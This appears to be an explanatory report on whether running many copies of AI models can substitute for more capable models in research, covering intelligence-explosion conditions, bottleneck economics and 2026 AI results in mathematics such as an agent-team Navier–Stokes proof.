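Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has names for the two ways of going beyond human ability. The definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence, by contrast, is at least as fast as a human mind and far more intelligent. (Bostrom's remaining category is a mind that does what people do, only faster.)

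A collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it is best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do things that people can't do in practice. Bostrom compares the gap between it and us to the gap between humans and other animals. Having a million dogs would help with searching a forest, because they could each take a part of it, but it wouldn't help them prove a theorem.

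Bostrom also thinks the difference may matter less in the long run. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, he argues that the types differ in "direct reach" (the tasks each can do now) but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A very large number of weaker copies might do the research that produces a better model, but only if they can already do every essential part of AI research or have people to do the parts they can't.

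### Many attempts at one problem

Numbers replace ability most directly when many copies try the same problem and one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
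| 0.01 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that succeeds once in 100 tries needs about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success, and one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries needs about 30,000. A developer with millions of copies could make either number of attempts, but more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding.

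Someone also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones. When *p* is 0.01, about half of the answers it accepts are right. When *p* is 0.0001, only about 1 percent are. A weaker model therefore needs a much more accurate checker. Checking is nearly perfect for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Proposals for new research directions are close to the worst case, since nobody may know for years whether they were good.

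Repeated attempts also help less in practice than the formula suggests. Zarov and colleagues' model solved 24 percent of its olympiad-level proofs when it worked alone. If it had that chance on every problem, eight independent attempts with a perfect judge would solve 89 percent. The team scored only 39 percent, and separate attempts with a selector did about as well. Some of the shortfall probably comes from selecting the wrong answer. But problems also differ in difficulty, and the model may nearly always solve some and never solve others, in which case repeated attempts add little or nothing on either kind.

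Vals AI's test of web applications allows a rough comparison between a team of copies of a weaker model and a single stronger one. At medium effort, a team of GPT 6 Sol copies closed about half the gap between a single Sol and a single Claude Opus 5.5, and cost about a quarter less than Opus.

Longer tasks make repetition much less effective. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the AI completes half the time. Tadepalli cites a simple model by Toby Ord in which an AI has the same chance of failing during each hour's worth of that work. In this model, the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one time horizon.

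| Length of task | Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time horizon | 50% | 1 |
| 5 time horizons | 3% | 22 |
| 10 time horizons | 0.1% | about 700 |
| 20 time horizons | one in a million | about 700,000 |
| 50 time horizons | one in 10^15 | about 8 × 10^14 |

On these assumptions, a million attempts extend a model's reach about twentyfold. METR finds that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a single copy of a new model would match that reach in about 19 months. A billion copies of the old model would extend its reach to only about 30 times its horizon.

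The copies need far fewer attempts if they can check their work along the way. If they divide the task of 20 horizons into 20 steps of one horizon each and repeat each step until it succeeds, they need two attempts per step on average, or 40 in all instead of 700,000. So many weaker copies can do long projects that none of them could finish alone, provided the project can be divided into steps and someone can tell whether each step is right.

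### Two conditions for an intelligence explosion

Tadepalli uses his own model to examine whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with the number of chips and human staff held fixed. He calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion. He keeps the idea production function, including λ and β, but replaces the single quantity of research effort with a long list of tasks.

Capability in this model is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is again the work each chip yields on those tasks, so if the number of chips is fixed, efficiency determines the amount of AI labour. Tadepalli measures this labour in researcher equivalents. The company assigns its people and chips to tasks in the most productive way.

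Research needs all of its tasks done, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how fully it does so. (This σ is unrelated to the variance σ² in the formula for averaging opinions.) When σ is zero, one task can't replace another at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from earlier economic models, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

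With that value, his formula gives the following amounts of research effort, as multiples of what the human staff would supply alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI researcher equivalents per person | 100 per person | 1,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4.3 times | 5.5 times | 5.8 times |
| 90 percent | 11 times | 68 times | 207 times |
| 99 percent | 11 times | 101 times | 959 times |

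When AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour hardly matters, because people still have to do the other half. With only ten AI researcher equivalents per person, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent adds nothing, because there isn't enough AI labour to cover them all.

A better AI raises both capability and efficiency, and so raises research effort, but the next improvement is then harder to find. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks only people can do by μ percent. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

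- efficiency returns: λη/β is greater than 1
- capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) is greater than 1

The efficiency condition means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the work a chip can do. The capability condition means that each doubling also more than doubles the limit that human-only tasks would set if AI labour were unlimited. The lower of the two returns determines the pace of progress in the long run. The remaining human tasks limit progress if the return to capability is too low. If the return to efficiency is too low, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers grows too slowly to make up for problems getting harder.

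### Why copies may be the scarcer input

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, based on the average of four published estimates, and staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to supply the next doubling. If the returns were about 6 percent lower, they would fall to the threshold of 1.

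He measures capability with METR's time horizons, but credits only 46 percent of their growth to better software, since the rest came from larger training runs. He uses the tasks METR has timed to estimate how research work divides into short and long tasks. By that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. His estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

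Both central estimates are above one, but the intervals are wide enough that either condition could fail. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the literature. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. He warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose the ranges and on data from past AI development.

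He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. With a fixed number of chips, more efficient AI means more copies, so efficiency is the part of the model most closely related to the number of copies. The result is odd for a paper that begins with Radford and the freshmen, because it means a shortage of workers is more likely than a shortage of the ability to do the work.

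The strength of this conclusion depends on a few uncertain numbers. Three of the four estimates of efficiency growth are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is about 1.1-fold. Leaving out the fourth estimate, while keeping half the weight on running costs and half on training, raises the efficiency returns to about 1.24. Using only the fourth would lower them to 0.1. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

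The capability estimate may be too high. Only 15 timed tasks took people longer than four hours, and the calculation relies on those to represent the long projects that matter most. A more direct measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this share rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The rest of the work therefore shrank by about a quarter in five months, while Tadepalli's trend implies a fall of about 65 percent. At Anthropic's rate, the same formula gives capability returns just under one, which makes capability the tighter limit.

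That evidence covers only five months at one company, and companies may hand work to AI systems more slowly than the systems learn to do it. Still, it is reason to doubt that copies are clearly the scarcer input. The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, and it assumes that people will always do some of the tasks.

### Whether smarter models beat more models

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that making AI copies smarter often helps more than adding copies, and they point to differences between human researchers. Researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. A small improvement in an AI system might likewise be worth a very large number of extra copies.

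Their evidence is mostly the distribution of citations, along with the high pay of exceptional researchers in fields such as AI. Both probably exaggerate the differences in ability. Papers that are already famous attract more citations, and whoever publishes a result first gets most of the credit, even if a rival was only a month behind. Pay also reflects scarcity. A company may pay a researcher a very high salary because it can't copy her, as it could an AI model.

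Much of the apparent conflict between Tadepalli's efficiency result and MacAskill and Moorhouse comes from definitions. Tadepalli counts doing a task better at the same cost as an efficiency gain. By that definition, a model that chose research directions better than any person would be more efficient rather than more capable, although most people would call it smarter. Within each task, he still assumes that enough mediocre work equals one piece of excellent work. He thinks this is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. But choosing a research direction is a single task, and the objection about Radford applies equally to it.

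Under his formula, which improvement is worth more depends on how many of the tasks AI can do. If AI can do half the tasks and supplies the labour of ten researchers per person, doubling that labour raises research effort from 4.3 to 4.8 times the human level, while extending AI to 60 percent of the tasks raises it to 5.9 times. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, doubling the labour raises research effort from 11 to 20 times, while extending AI to 95 percent adds nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse are therefore more likely to be right while people still do much of the work, and the number of copies matters more once AI can do nearly all of it.

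Better models might also run out of room to improve. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith discusses the view that intelligence has diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, since past some point there is little left to improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict events such as elections, and that trained people are already near that limit. Smith is unsure whether intelligence has diminishing returns in general, but he still expects large gains from AI because companies can build more of it whenever they like, which nobody can do with people.

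Research includes both kinds of work. Finding a proof is more like chess, where machines went far beyond the best people. Guessing which of ten untested drugs will work may be more like predicting an election. For the drugs, a hundred copies that run more trials could be more useful than one brilliant copy that thinks harder about the same data.

### Training a better model or running more copies

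A developer also has to divide its computing power between training models and running them. Training uses the same amount however many copies run afterwards, while each extra copy adds to the amount used for running. More training can produce a more capable model, or a smaller one that is equally capable, which lets the same chips run more copies.

In experiments with a simple board game, Andy Jones found in 2021 that each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in the compute used during play. A weakly trained player could also match a better one by searching longer. Extra training seems to save less running compute in language models. Developers get the best results from a training budget when they increase model size and data together. From this, Forethought infers that halving the compute needed to run a model, at the same ability, takes about four times the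 effective training compute.

These rates imply a rough way to divide computing between training and running a model. Suppose a developer wants a fixed amount of research work, at a fixed level of ability, for the least total computing. If doubling the training computing halves the computing needed to do the work, the developer should use equal amounts for training and running. If halving it takes four times the training computing, the developer should use twice as much for running as for training. Forethought cites an estimate that an even split is about right, so it looks inefficient either to train one superb model and run few copies or to run a vast number of copies of a model trained with little computing.

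A developer that plans to run very many copies has a reason to use more compute for training. With the even split, a developer that wanted a hundred times as much research work would use ten times as much compute for training and ten times as much for running, so each unit of work would take a tenth as much compute to run. There is a limit to how far this can go. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that each method of trading training compute for running compute, or the reverse, saves about a factor of ten in one and requires an increase of somewhat more than that in the other. This includes making repeated attempts where answers are easy to check.

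The exchange rate between training compute and running compute for language models also casts doubt on Forethought's estimate that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year. That estimate assumes that a tenfold increase in effective training compute cuts the compute needed to run a model tenfold. At the language-model rate, where quadrupling training compute halves running compute, the cut is only about 3.2-fold, and the population grows 8-fold a year. The efficiency estimate Tadepalli gives the most weight, which excludes the effect of cheaper hardware, is also about 3.2-fold a year. Prices have fallen faster, partly because developers gave small models extra training to make them cheap to run.

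A developer also doesn't have to use one model for everything. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that the quality of a company's best researchers matters more than that of its typical ones. A few copies of an expensive model could choose the experiments and judge the results while many copies of a cheaper one write the code and run the tests, much as Krush and the grandmasters sorted through the analysis of a larger group. The number of cheaper copies that a few better ones can direct depends on how often the cheaper ones make mistakes that only a better model can find.

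## How tasks AI cannot do limit the rest

A company can pass a difficult judgement to a better model only if some model can make it. Otherwise people have to make it, however many copies are ready to do the rest of the work. Economists call a task or input a bottleneck when it is so scarce that adding more of the others hardly raises output.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this idea into the economics of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They described research, like the production of goods, as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. In their model, the remaining human tasks could hold growth back, but growth could still explode if AI fully automated both research and production. Charles Jones, who also developed the idea production function, and Benjamin Jones, who described the burden of knowledge, have since built on this approach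 in separate work.

### From Amdahl's law to a ceiling on research

Amdahl's law applies to tasks AI can't do in the same way as to serial work. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks, and AI can do the tasks that fill five of them. If AI does those tasks ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks. If AI does them instantly, it still takes five. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work *k* times as fast,

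speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

As *k* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *a*), which is 2 when AI does half the work and 10 when it does nine tenths.

The law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each task. Researchers can often do better than that by using more of whatever is cheap. An engineer with unlimited simulations, for instance, might need fewer prototypes. How far this can go depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli also uses. At zero, Amdahl's law holds unchanged. At 1 or above, unlimited work on some tasks can make up for any shortage of the others. In between, unlimited AI on a share *a* of the tasks multiplies research effort by at most

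ceiling = (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| σ | AI does half the tasks | 90 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 720 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 2/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

When σ is 0.5 and AI does half the tasks, the ceiling of 4 comes from two doublings. The people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the other half, which doubles the work done there. Each discovery also needs only half as much of that work as before, because AI can do unlimited work on its half.

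These are multiples of research effort, so duplication cuts the speed-up further.

### The share of the budget that goes to machines

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built the fullest version of this model for research. Its three main quantities are the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He writes the last as θ, where σ = 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 is the same as a σ of 0.5. (This θ is unrelated to the constant in the formula for logarithmic returns.) He counts microscopes and particle accelerators as machines, along with AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does more of it per dollar.

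In the model, only work per dollar matters, so a laboratory that can run ten times as many copies for the same money gains as much as one whose copies each become ten times as productive. The model therefore applies directly to increases in the number of copies.

For small improvements, the elasticity of progress to machine productivity equals the share of the research budget that goes to machines. If that share is a third and machines become 1 percent more productive, a laboratory can get the same work from them while saving about 0.33 percent of its total budget, which it can spend on more research of every kind. In the United States and other rich countries, pay accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so a third is roughly right. If anything it is too high, because the other third includes buildings and materials.

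The elasticity also falls as machines improve, because the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on the people it still needs. If σ is 0.5 and machines initially take up a third of the budget, making them ten times as productive speeds up research 1.7-fold, and making them a hundred times as productive speeds it up 2.04-fold. No improvement in the machines can speed it up more than 2.25-fold.

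Jones works through several larger changes, all with σ set to 0.5 and a third of the budget spent on machines. In the cases where machines take over new tasks, he assumes they already do half of all research tasks.

| Change | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| AI becomes unlimited at half of today's machine tasks, and other machines stay the same | 1.44 times |
| All machines become unlimited at the tasks they do today | 2.25 times |
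| Machines take over every human task but are no more productive than today | 2.25 times |
| Machines become unlimited and take over a quarter of the human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become unlimited and take over 90 percent of the human tasks | 225 times |

The first two rows assume that AI never learns to do anything that a person does now. Hardly anyone who expects a country of geniuses has that in mind, so these rows are a poor reason to doubt that AI will speed up science much. The last two rows are much closer to that expectation, and the gap between them shows how much the speedup depends on the share of tasks AI can do.

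Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, the same speed-up as Forethought's century of progress in a decade. In his example, machines must take over about half of human researchers' current tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible, so even millions of genius-level AI copies would fall short if they could do less than that. If machines take over 60 percent of the tasks, they must also become about a hundred times as productive as they are now. At 80 percent, ten times as productive is enough.

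The cost of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen more than tenfold a year, so the productivity condition looks easier to meet than the condition on tasks. Meeting the productivity condition is still not trivial, because in the model the laboratory's other machines must improve too.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

At 90 percent automation, the ceiling is 10 if σ is 0 and 1,000 if σ is two thirds. For the value of σ, Jones relies mainly on a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it below zero in all of them. For the median field it was about −1, which makes σ 0.5. However, they inferred this from differences between the people working on a project. Nobody seems to have measured how well a machine's work on one task makes up for too little human work on another.

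In *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) points out that computers now do about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as they did five decades ago, while the productivity of the whole economy has only tripled. Statistical software can analyse a million observations in seconds, which would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't seem to be learning about the economy ten times as fast as they used to. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one step in drug design far easier but left many others unchanged.

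These examples show that enormous gains on a few tasks don't produce comparable gains overall, but they are weak evidence about σ. Computers account for only about 3 percent of income in American business. Even with no ceiling (σ = 1), a 10^17-fold improvement on 3 percent of the tasks would raise output only about threefold, which is no more than it actually grew.

Spending on computers is better evidence. If σ is below 1 and something becomes much cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, even though they use far more of it. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even as computers spread almost everywhere. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this to argue that σ is well below 1 across the economy.

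### Weak links in the American economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call bottlenecks "weak links". They set σ at 0.3, based mostly on studies of how easily capital can replace labour. If anything, those studies should overstate σ, because businesses also adapt by automating more tasks.

They then needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. No record of this exists, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks each industry has always needed and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over a little under 2 percent of the tasks people still did.

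Jones and Tonetti use these figures to calculate that the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Machines get better at a given task much faster than people do, so most of the benefit comes from moving tasks to them. Further improvement on the tasks machines already did would soon have made little difference.

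The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. It ranges from 57 percent to more than 100 percent as σ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the calculated advantage of machines over people nearly disappears. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results.

By the same logic, some advances that sound dramatic would bring only small gains. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so at a σ of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country at most about 2 percent richer. If AI did all the thinking work that now earns a third of national income, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by just under a fifth at a σ of 0.3. That figure applies only if the people AI replaces do no other work. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well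 as anyone, the gain would be closer to 80 percent.

For their forecast, Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures using a model in which machines help produce ideas, and ideas lead to better machines and more automation.

- If machines improve as they have in business generally, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without AI's acceleration.
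- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

In newer simulations that Charles Jones presented in May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026), growth in the second case reaches 13 percent by 2040. So the model still allows an explosion in growth, but delays it until, in his words, "the vast majority of the weak links" are gone.

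Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. A reply from the optimists' side, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but disputes the speed of automation they put into it. It reasonably objects that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, after which σ would hardly matter because the weak links would no longer be human. Growth would then reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, with energy among the new limits. The 2030 date is a guess that relies on benchmarks of thinking tasks to predict progress on physical ones.

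### How fast the remaining tasks go

The simulation by Davidson and colleagues reached a singularity within six years, even though it left people with 95 percent of the tasks outside software research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks, so it does not contradict the limits described above.

Their main model combines tasks as if σ were 1. Whether growth explodes then depends on labour's share of national income, how quickly the returns to research diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks AI can do. They took the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a study of progress in AI algorithms. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent is enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in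 computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware.

The 13 percent figure depends mostly on the assumption about σ. When σ is 1, a millionfold increase in AI labour on 13 percent of the tasks raises output about sixfold, and the next millionfold increase raises it sixfold again. When σ is 0.5, no amount of AI labour on those tasks can raise output by more than about a third. The 13 percent threshold and the six-year figure are therefore of little use for predicting what would happen in an economy with real bottlenecks.

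Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but argue that AI can keep taking over more tasks, and that growth can still explode if it does so fast enough. Under the ceiling formula, each halving of the share of tasks left to people raises the ceiling 2.7-fold at a σ of 0.3 and fourfold at 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's equations contain the same effect, so the two groups largely agree about the mechanism. Which group is right depends on how fast AI takes over the tasks that people still do.

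| Human tasks that AI takes over each year | Left after ten years | Rise in the ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Rise in the ceiling, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent, as in American business since 1950 | 82 percent | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 percent, as in computers | 66 percent | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 18 percent | 14 percent | 17 times | 53 times |
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 20,000 times | 1 million times |

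At the historical rates, tasks that only people can do would prevent most of the gain that a very large number of copies could bring. At 50 percent a year, those tasks would hardly matter within a few years, whichever value of σ is right.

The one recent measurement from inside an AI company is close to the fastest row. At the pace Anthropic reported between March and August 2026, the work that AI can't complete with only high-level supervision would halve in a year. But Anthropic's work is mostly computer-based, and people still have to do the supervising. New tools also tend to create new work for people. Particle physicists, for example, benefited greatly from computers, and people still do a large share of the important tasks in their field.

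If AI never learned to do a few tasks, infinite growth would be impossible, but a very large speed-up would not. Suppose people always had to do 3 percent of the research tasks they do now, one of the cases that Jones and Tonetti simulate for the economy. The ceiling on research effort would still be at least 150 times today's level at a σ of 0.3, and 1,100 times at 0.5. Forethought's century of progress in a decade requires effort to rise a little over a thousandfold by the end of the decade, so it would be out of reach at a σ of 0.3 and barely possible at 0.5.

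The share of tasks left to people will also fall at different speeds in different fields. Benjamin Jones expects a superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in particle physics or drug development, where much of it is experiment. He adds that the economy combines the results of all these fields and has bottlenecks of its own, so overall growth would depend more on the slow fields than on the fast ones.

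## AI agents in mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics comes closest to a fair test of what AI copies can do, because it lacks most of the bottlenecks in other fields. Mathematicians don't need laboratories or trial training runs. Their work consists of thinking, reading and finding someone to check the result. If copies can speed up any science in proportion to their number, it should be mathematics, and in 2026 AI companies put very large numbers of copies to work on it.

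### How a computer checks a proof

Journal referees can take months or years to check a long proof and still miss an error. Proofs from millions of AI copies would overwhelm them, and if a model's proofs are seldom correct, they need far more accurate checking than a referee can provide.

Lean, a programming language for proofs, removes most of this work. The author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. For example, the theorem might be that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's standard library, Mathlib, defines an even number as one that equals some whole number added to itself. If *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, the author gives *r* + *s* as that number for the sum, then uses the rules of arithmetic to show that *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*). A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts the theorem only if every step follows from a definition,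 an axiom or a theorem it has already checked. It checks a 200-page proof the same way.

Someone still has to read the theorem's formal statement, because the kernel can't check whether the code expresses what mathematicians meant. But this is far less reading than the full proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI model's 199-page proof of a theorem that takes nine lines to state formally.

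Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts so long that few of them bothered. AI systems now do much of this work, a process Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* calls "autoformalizing". After OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, another of the company's models translated the proof into Lean and checked it in 17 hours. The agents had sent one another 2.7 million messages while working on it. As noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* points out, nobody could review all of those messages, but that isn't necessary because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how.

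### Thirty-two problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measures how much faster mathematicians and AI systems now solve open problems, which it ranks by how often research papers mention them. AI systems and the people working with them resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

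The older rate was therefore less than one problem a year, and the new one is nearly seventy times as high. Comparing with a different list gives a similar ratio. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed conjectures named on Wikipedia and found that about half were still open after 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve roughly one problem every year and a half from a list of 100 open problems, so solving 32 in six months is about ninety times as fast.

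The count probably overstates the speed-up for mathematics as a whole. AI companies deliberately targeted famous problems, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one. Most mathematicians work on questions that few papers mention, and a ranking by mentions leaves those out.

djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report that they also made up about a fifth of the results that OpenAI released in October (78 of 372). A counterexample is a single exception that disproves a conjecture about, for example, every number or every shape, and looking for one is the kind of search that benefits most from running many AI copies.

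### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the company organised the agents.

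The work began on September 1, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The researchers gave all the unsolved problems to groups of agents running on an unreleased model. The agents could message others in their own group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. On Navier–Stokes, some groups had to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others had to prove that smooth flows can break down.

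Splitting the groups this way was a sensible precaution against shared biases. The mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes", so agents that had learned from the same literature might all have chosen the wrong side.

Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to settle an easier question of the same kind, about the Euler equations for fluids without friction. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution into the agents' prompts. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this help found the proof 88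 hours after the first agents started.

The project used about 130 billion tokens. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one day of a researcher's work, which would make this 260,000 days, or about a thousand years of work for one person. The agents sent about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they mostly worked alone.

Part of the work was still serial. If the Euler group started when the others did, the others couldn't use its solution until more than half of the 88 hours had passed, and extra agents on Navier–Stokes wouldn't have shortened that wait.

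People made several of the important decisions, including which versions of the problem to assign and when to switch all work to Navier–Stokes. A mathematician was involved more continuously in Google DeepMind's largest recent result. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that Carlo Pagano had guided a team of agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about objects in number theory called class groups.

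### One agent and one prompt

A month after the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Almost none of the results came from a team of agents. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent, according to Leech and colleagues. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6 percent of them.

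OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into tokens and dollars. The dollar figure below for the Navier–Stokes proof uses the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Willison calculated that OpenAI's whole September effort, which used 300 billion tokens, would have cost $15 million at that price.

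| | Navier–Stokes proof | Average October result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 10,000 | usually 1 |
| Tokens | 130 billion | 1 to 20 million |
| Cost | about $6.5 million | $100 to $1,000 |

If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, each October result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included. All 4,000 attempts together would then have used at most 80 billion tokens, well below the total for Navier–Stokes alone. Teams building web applications showed the same pattern on a small scale.

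The largest October result was progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, and the hypothesis is that all those still in question have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to rule out any strip of fixed width. OpenAI said this proof didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed far more than three hours of computing. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis on November 20, working with the company's internal models.

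Checking the proofs took longer than producing them. Of the October results, 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which is normal for new mathematics.

### How much the number of agents contributed

OpenAI has reported no attempt at Navier–Stokes with one agent or with a hundred, so nobody knows how much the other 9,900 contributed. If speed rose in proportion to the number of agents, one agent would have needed 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years. If it rose with the square root of the number, as it did for the nine agents that Zarov and colleagues trained for teamwork, one agent would have needed about a year.

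Most of that team's gain came from extra thinking, and the same may be true of Navier–Stokes. But one of OpenAI's agents would take a century to write 130 billion tokens, so a developer that needs that much thinking has to run many agents in parallel. One agent could have finished the proof in a year if it had taken only 1 percent as many tokens.

The model also changed during the effort, as OpenAI began training it on August 28 and moved the agents to a better version partway through. OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest named model. By October, agents working alone were solving problems that had been open for decades. A later version might therefore have solved Navier–Stokes with far fewer agents, though it's equally possible that it couldn't have.

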